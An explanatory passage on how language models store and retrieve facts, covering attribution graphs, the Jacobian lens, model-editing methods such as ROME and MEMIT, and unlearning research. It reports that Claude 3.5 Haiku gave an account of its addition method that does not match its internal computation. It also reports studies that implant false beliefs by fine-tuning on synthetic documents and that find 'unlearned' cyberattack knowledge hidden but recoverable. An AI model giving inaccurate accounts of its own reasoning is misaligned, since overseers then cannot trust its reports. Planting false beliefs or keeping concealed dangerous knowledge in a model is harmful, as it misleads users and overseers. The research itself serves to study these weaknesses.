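The one-layer model that Huang and colleagues trained had to output the relation before it could output the answer. A deeper network has other options. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In parallel paths within one pass through the network, some components could promote the names of capitals while others promote places in Texas, and "Austin" would win because both groups promote it. The model could also take two hidden steps, finding "Texas" in one layer and looking up its capital in a later one. Or it could write "Dallas is in Texas" and continue from there, as models do in a chain of thought.

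The number of layers limits how many hidden steps fit into one forward pass. This limit doesn't apply to steps the model writes out, because each new token starts again at the first layer.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers have to follow many components at once to find out how a model combines information. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method on an 18-layer model.

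The researchers first train a transcoder to stand in for all the model's MLPs. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention shares and add whatever the transcoder gets wrong as error terms. With these and the rescaling steps held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. Feature *s* contributes

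*a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

to feature *t*, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ is how much one unit of it adds to the input of *t*. The graph draws an arrow for each contribution. The researchers then delete the weak arrows and group related features by hand.

Because a graph describes the transcoder, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

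These graphs still leave out most of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also don't show why a head attends to one token rather than another, because the method holds the attention shares fixed.

### Adding 36 and 59

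In one successful case, Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, where features for a 6 and a 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path has to carry a 1, and the estimate can be rough, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

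The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is a lookup in a memorized table of one-digit sums. Addition in Haiku therefore uses both memorized sums and calculation, the two possibilities that Merullo and colleagues left open.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

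When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while the features that do the addition developed separately during training. A model can therefore answer correctly and still misdescribe its method.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin". In parallel, "capital" features activate features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin".

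Experiments on the original model supported this. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. To find the "California" features, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Replacing the "Texas" features with these in the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".

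So the model does use a hidden "Texas" step, but the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips it. A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model took two steps.

### When the first answer comes too late

Language models often struggle with questions like this when they have to answer at once. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because a pass goes through each layer only once, in order. If "Texas" becomes available in layer 20 but the weights that link Texas to Austin are in layer 10, the model can't go back to use them. When the researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the model could often answer questions it had got wrong.

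This fits the evidence that MLPs in the early and middle layers do much of the enrichment. It should matter less for facts that a model can also retrieve in its last layers, as Gemma and Llama did with some of the invented films.

Ravfogel and colleagues cite more recent work, including a 2025 paper by Khandelwal and Pavlick, as evidence that models sometimes map a question directly to the correct answer, with no sign that they represent the intermediate entity.

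### What hidden steps cost

Ravfogel and colleagues also calculated how large a network has to be to answer questions of *k* steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", where *k* is 2. There are again *N* subjects and *R* relations, and each subject has its own embedding. For a single step, they had shown that vectors with on the order of *R* log *N* dimensions are enough. For more steps, they designed three networks, whose sizes grow as follows:

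| Design | Layers | Vector length | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden steps, facts in the MLPs | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *N* × *R* |
| Hidden steps, answers in the embeddings | *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* + *k* | *R*ᵏ log *N* |
| Written steps | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

The first design puts a complete lookup table in every layer, so a fact is never in the wrong layer. The second design stores the answer to every question about a person in that person's embedding. With ten relations, there are 1,000 three-step questions about each person. If there are a million people, each answer takes about 20 bits, so an embedding has to hold about 20,000 bits. If the model writes out the intermediate steps, the embedding needs to hold only the ten direct answers, or about 200 bits.

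No design that relies on hidden steps can avoid this trade-off entirely. Let *D* be the number of bits in one embedding and *W* the number of bits in all the attention and MLP weights. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a network that makes no errors must satisfy both

*W* ≥ (*R* − 1)*N* log₂(*N*/*e*) − *ND* − *RD*
*W* ≥ *p*(*R*ᵏ(log₂ *N* − 1) − *D*) − *RD*

where *p* is *N*/(2*R*²ᵏ), rounded down. By the first line, facts that don't fit in the embeddings have to be in the other weights. The second line comes from *p* subjects whose chains of relations don't overlap. Each has *R*ᵏ answers, and the weights have to supply whatever its embedding can't hold. For embeddings of intermediate size, the researchers suspect that the true requirement is higher than the one they could prove.

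The trade-off arises because the network looks up only the embeddings of the tokens in the question. The embedding of *x*'s wife may contain her mother's name, but the network can't use it because the wife's name isn't in the text. If the model writes the wife's name, it can use that token's embedding in the next pass and so answer the two-step question as two one-step questions.

Most people don't have their own embedding in a real language model, but writing a name should have a similar benefit. The name goes through the early layers again, so those layers can enrich it even if the model first worked out the name in a late layer.

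### Reading hidden steps with the Jacobian lens

The lenses described at the start have trouble with hidden steps. The logit lens becomes unreliable in earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer and skip the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to show these hidden steps. Shone and Dunlap used the same lens to interpret neurons.

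For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute how a small change to the activation *h* at one position *t* would change the final vector at that position and every later one, *t*′. They average these effects over positions and about a thousand texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the unembedding and softmax as usual. Without *J*_ℓ, this is the logit lens. In a single text, an activation's effect depends on how the model is using it there. Averaging across texts isolates the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

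The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction *v* in every layer, which makes it possible to exchange one concept for another. The researchers write an activation as

*h* = *c*₁*v*_spider + *c*₂*v*_ant + rest

and swap *c*₁ and *c*₂. If *c*₁ is 5 and *c*₂ is 1, the new activation contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest stays the same.

They tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

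On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer for the new concept 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already partly encodes "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

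The order of steps is clearer in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made the model more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because different steps remained after each replacement. The first addition seems to work some other way, since swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect.

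### A shared space for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that the lens can describe the J-space. It consists of positively weighted sums of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. There are more lens directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap, as features in superposition do.

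To test whether this small part causes most of the effect, the researchers computed a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 questions. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but kept the concept's J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6 percent. So swapping the remainder mostly worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

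Many lookups can use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, although the arithmetic swaps had worked. Overall, 76 of 192 trials succeeded.

Other processing bypasses the J-space even when it uses the same information. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

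### What the model can do without it

The researchers then removed most of the J-space's content. At every token, they found the ten most active lens directions and deleted the activation's component along each, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the intact model was about to say, so that any damage would come from lost intermediate results rather than blocked answers.

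With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But the model did about as well as before at multiple-choice exam questions, finding answers in a given text, and judging sentiment or grammar. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text partly substitutes for the J-space.

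Their paper counts one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, but its results support this only for some formats. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in the model's own words, the damaged Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The damaged model could still recognize the right answer among four options, but it often failed to produce an answer itself. Elhelo and colleagues found similar differences between formats. Trivia questions also often describe their subject instead of naming it, so some may need a hidden step to identify it.

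The lens misses some intermediate results because each of its directions stands for a single token, and many names span several. So the researchers also built directions for whole words and names from the average activations just before the model would output them. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer to a question about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

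### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialized processes work separately, and information becomes available to all of them once it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* but point out several differences in mechanism.

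In the brain, they argue, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first draft of the paper didn't show this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then tested it by blending the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The abrupt switch also occurred outside the J-space, though less sharply, so it isn't unique to the proposed workspace.

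Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active directions was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But many of the directions are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Items also competed for limited capacity to some extent. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the answer appeared near the top of the lens's ranking in 95 percent of trials, but this fell to 72 percent when the model also had to think about something else.

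Two differences between the brain and a transformer remain. The theory predicts that the brain has neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. The brain can also keep information active by sending it around in loops, but information moves in only one direction during a transformer's pass. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers may partly make up for this, and that a model can also return to its earlier results by writing them down.

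### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Written steps should help with questions that combine several facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that they also help with questions that need only one. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions.

Their measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 2 percent of the time, its pass@1 is 0.02 but its pass@100 is about 0.87. A high value at *k* = 100 means the model can reach the answer, even if it rarely does. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for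 a precise comparison.

The researchers then looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with other text:

| Replacement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Let me think." repeated to the original length | Extra computation without content |
| "Let me think." once | Whether switching reasoning on is enough |
| Facts taken from the reasoning | The content |
| Meaningless text as long as the list of facts | The length of the list |

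The repeated phrase raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. The single phrase did worse than the repeated one, so part of the gain came from the extra tokens. Very long filler hurt results, which declined on one set beyond about 2,000 tokens.

Unlike written steps, filler can't carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer, because its words are the same whatever the model computes. It gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the number of successive steps.

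To test whether the content of the reasoning helped, Gekhman and colleagues had a language model list the facts mentioned in it. They removed statements that repeated the question or gave either the correct answer or the model's own answer. Even with reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better with the remaining facts in its prompt than with meaningless text of the same length. On one set of questions, it did as well with the list as with full reasoning.

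For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the list with the tenth king left out. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

The researchers call this factual priming, and conclude that it accounts for most of the benefit of reasoning. Whether it does seems to depend on the measure. In another of their experiments, normal reasoning reached 27.9 and 56.9 percent on a single attempt, only slightly more than the filler. The recalled facts seem to matter more for answers that the model reaches only after many attempts. The filter removed only statements linking the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list.

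Ravfogel and colleagues suggest their theorem could help explain why reasoning improves recall, but under the theorem, writing out steps doesn't help with a question that takes only one step. A better explanation may be that models store some facts under the wrong key, as one model did with the employers in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. A model that has mostly seen Nepal's kings in a list may need the first nine names as the key to the tenth, and writing them out provides that key when the question doesn't.

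Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time on one set of questions and 71.1 percent on the other. When at least one was false, it was right only 26.4 and 32.2 percent of the time. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts in which the model recalled facts and all of them were correct would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on the first set and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on the second.

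## What editing and erasing facts shows

If an MLP matrix works as an associative memory, a little algebra should be enough to replace one fact in it without retraining. Meng and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced causal tracing. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer. Researchers have argued since 2023 about what its success proves.

### Deriving the edit

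ROME edits *W*_down, the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations into the output the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the whole list of activations as the key, as in the construction by Garcia and colleagues, and the layer's output as the value.

Let the columns of *K* be the keys that the matrix already handles, and the columns of *V* their values. Assume that training has chosen *W* to make the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

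*WC* = *VK*ᵀ, with *C* = *KK*ᵀ

The edited matrix *Ŵ* has to return a new value *v* for the key *k* exactly, and otherwise keep the old error as small as it can. The exact requirement adds one term with an unknown vector Λ:

*ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, so

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

where the value of Λ follows from *Ŵk* = *v*. The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and what the matrix returns now. The whole edit is one outer product. The formula doesn't need the old keys themselves, only *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

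For a small example, let the old keys be nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), and let *W* return every key unchanged. We want (1, 1) to return (3, 1). The gap is (2, 0), and ROME adds (0.2, 1.8) to the first row of *W*. A plain outer product of the gap and the key, scaled to hit the same target, would add (1, 1):

| Key | Before | After ROME | After plain outer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
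| (1, 0), nine copies | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1), one copy | (0, 1) | (1.8, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both edits reach the target, but ROME's total squared error on the old keys is 3.6, compared with 10 for the plain version. ROME lowers the total by moving most of the change onto the rare key, which therefore has a larger error than in the plain version.

In a real model, the key is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts with different random openings. Gradient descent searches for the value *v*, the output vector that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Angela Merkel is a" close to the original ones. The search chooses *v* for its effect on all the later layers, so *v* doesn't have to resemble anything the edited layer contributed to the old answer.

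### How well it works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one after the edit in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that shared the original answer, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did about as well on the edited facts but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. After editing the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and colleagues, the new answer was more probable in only 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent without any edit.

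The edited model generated text crediting Curie with inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as the original model had. Edits generalized best when made around layer 18 at the last token of the subject, close to where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

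The edits work in only one direction, as with the reversal curse. Editing a model's information about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark the model outputs for Seattle.

### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once and called it MEMIT. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and those of *R* are the gaps between the new values and the current outputs, the change to the matrix is

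Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME requires the new value to be matched exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the error on old and new pairs together. In the example above, MEMIT's formula would move the output only 10/19 of the way to the new value, so (1, 1) would return about (2.05, 1). In practice, a constant in *C* sets how much weight the old keys get.

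MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model recalled 96.7 percent of them correctly, and 89.7 percent when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, falling from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, the model recalled only 21.0 percent of the edited facts correctly, down from 26.4 percent before any editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

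One likely reason is that ROME estimates *C* once, from ordinary text. The formula therefore gives no special protection to facts inserted by earlier edits, and the small errors on other keys add up. MEMIT also harms a model when it inserts facts one at a time, though more slowly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, but accuracy on neighboring facts fell steadily with both. AlphaEdit, a later method of the same kind, still did far worse than a swapped MLP in the 2026 test by Garcia and colleagues.

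### Tracing and editing disagree

The match between the best layers for editing and the layers that causal tracing picked out was a match between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it in several different layers. Their score for an edit is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

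score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layer 6 still scored 99 percent on average. In that layer, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

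This is partly because ROME left little variation to explain, since its average score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing one, although knowing a fact's location ought to matter most when erasing it.

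Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added. This is easy in the residual stream because the layers' outputs are summed there. Suppose that the unedited layers together give "German" a logit of 5.5. If the edited layer's new value gives "Danish" a logit of 8, the model favors "Danish" by about 12 to 1, even though every contribution to "German" is still there. ROME's search for *v* will find such a vector if one exists, because it optimizes only the model's predictions.

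They also argue that tracing finds where the activations carry a fact, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the output. Hochman and colleagues add that an edit may succeed because it changes a layer that the subject's vector must pass through, whether or not that layer supplies the fact. These explanations are compatible, and both predict what Hase and colleagues observed.

Inserting a fact also leaves a trace in the weights that ordinary training doesn't. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's update can reveal the edited layer, and that the edited matrix can help identify the fact's relation. The edit adds to the memory and doesn't reproduce the way training stored the original fact.

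### Facts that should follow

ROME's formula changes one association without updating the facts that depend on it. If cakes normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, recipes, bakery safety rules and the lifespan of ovens would also change. A model edited with ROME could give the new temperature when asked but use the old one when writing a recipe.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this with 24 false claims. Some were plausible news, some were subtle technical errors, and some were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They put each claim into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

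- *Prompting.* They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
- *Editing.* They broke the claim and its background into single sentences and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- *Synthetic documents.* They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test how far the change spread, the researchers gave the models tasks where the false claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the claim about cake, the tasks were to program a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted and fine-tuned models mostly gave answers consistent with the false claim. Models edited with AlphaEdit did not, and their answers often reflected only one aspect of it.

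In the next tests, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted and edited models usually gave up the claim, but models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes defended it with details from those documents. In linear probes, these models' activations for the false claims also resembled those for true ones.

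Absurd claims were the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to check a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such claims from genuine knowledge. The new law and the old one apparently coexist in the weights, and the question determines which one the model uses.

The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning. The background for the synthetic documents spelled out possible implications of each claim, so the training data may have included some of the answers. AlphaEdit also changes a model far less than training on 40,000 documents does. But the variety of the documents also helped, since training on paraphrases of the same background generalized less well. Variety helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies too, and an edit that inserts a single key and value can't provide it.

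Training can also teach a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that each followed from a list of facts in the prompt. The model then relied on new lists more than an ordinary model does. It still abandoned the listed facts when challenged repeatedly, whereas models with a single claim trained into their weights maintained that claim better. Training a false fact into the weights, where the model's other knowledge is stored, apparently helps it withstand argument.

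### Removed or only suppressed

Researchers also use a process called unlearning to train models to forget information, such as private data or knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. A model that has unlearned a fact stops giving the answer, but the fact may still be in its weights. The same may be true of the facts that Merullo and colleagues' edited model could no longer recall.

Researchers can test for the difference by retraining the model on some of the missing facts and testing it on others. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 100 people, chosen so that none gives a clue to another. If retraining on 50 of them brings back the other 50, the weights must have kept those facts. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published this test in 2024. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining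 returned to 88 percent of its original level.

In the second part of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained by various methods to forget facts about cybersecurity. On the usual multiple-choice test, some of these models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer instead of its letter. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

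Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some disrupt the model's processing whenever a text is about the subject targeted for removal. Others let the answer form in the earlier layers and suppress it shortly before the output. The other nine models may have lost the facts, or may still store them in a way this test doesn't detect.

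eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass found supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but it still understood French as well as before.

Training that only penalizes the answer should be expected to suppress a fact rather than erase it. The penalty disappears once the output changes, and the smallest change to the weights that achieves this may leave the stored fact intact. *Erase or Hide?* found that common unlearning methods create neurons that counteract the forbidden answer instead of weakening the ones that support it. Hase and colleagues proposed that edits work by the same kind of override. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies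 unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers behind a related paper, argues more generally that most methods barely change the weights, so the structure behind an ability survives.

Removing the weights directly seems to go further. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* identified hundreds of parameter vectors in two models that each promote words for one concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered these vectors, but ablating them removed the associated knowledge. The targets for single facts are more spread out. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove 15 of 18 facts, according to 凤凰网. After they removed the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. It had kept enough related knowledge to choose another famous Latin American writer.

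### What an edit proves about location

A successful ROME edit proves that a layer receives activations specific enough to identify the subject, and that the layer's output at the subject's name can determine the answer. A layer must meet both conditions to store facts about that subject, and before 2022 it wasn't obvious that either was met. The edit doesn't prove that the layer held the original fact, because the same edit works in almost every other layer too.

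To show where a fact is stored, researchers also need to find places where the intervention fails. Nief and colleagues found such places when they swapped weights in their experiments on invented films. Dugan and colleagues could go further when they swapped MLPs because they knew exactly which facts each MLP contained.

Developers can instead choose where a large language model will store certain knowledge before they train it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a pretraining method that confines knowledge with dangerous uses to particular modules, which developers can then switch on or off. Because researchers know where the knowledge is supposed to be, they can check whether switching off a module removes it or whether some is stored elsewhere.
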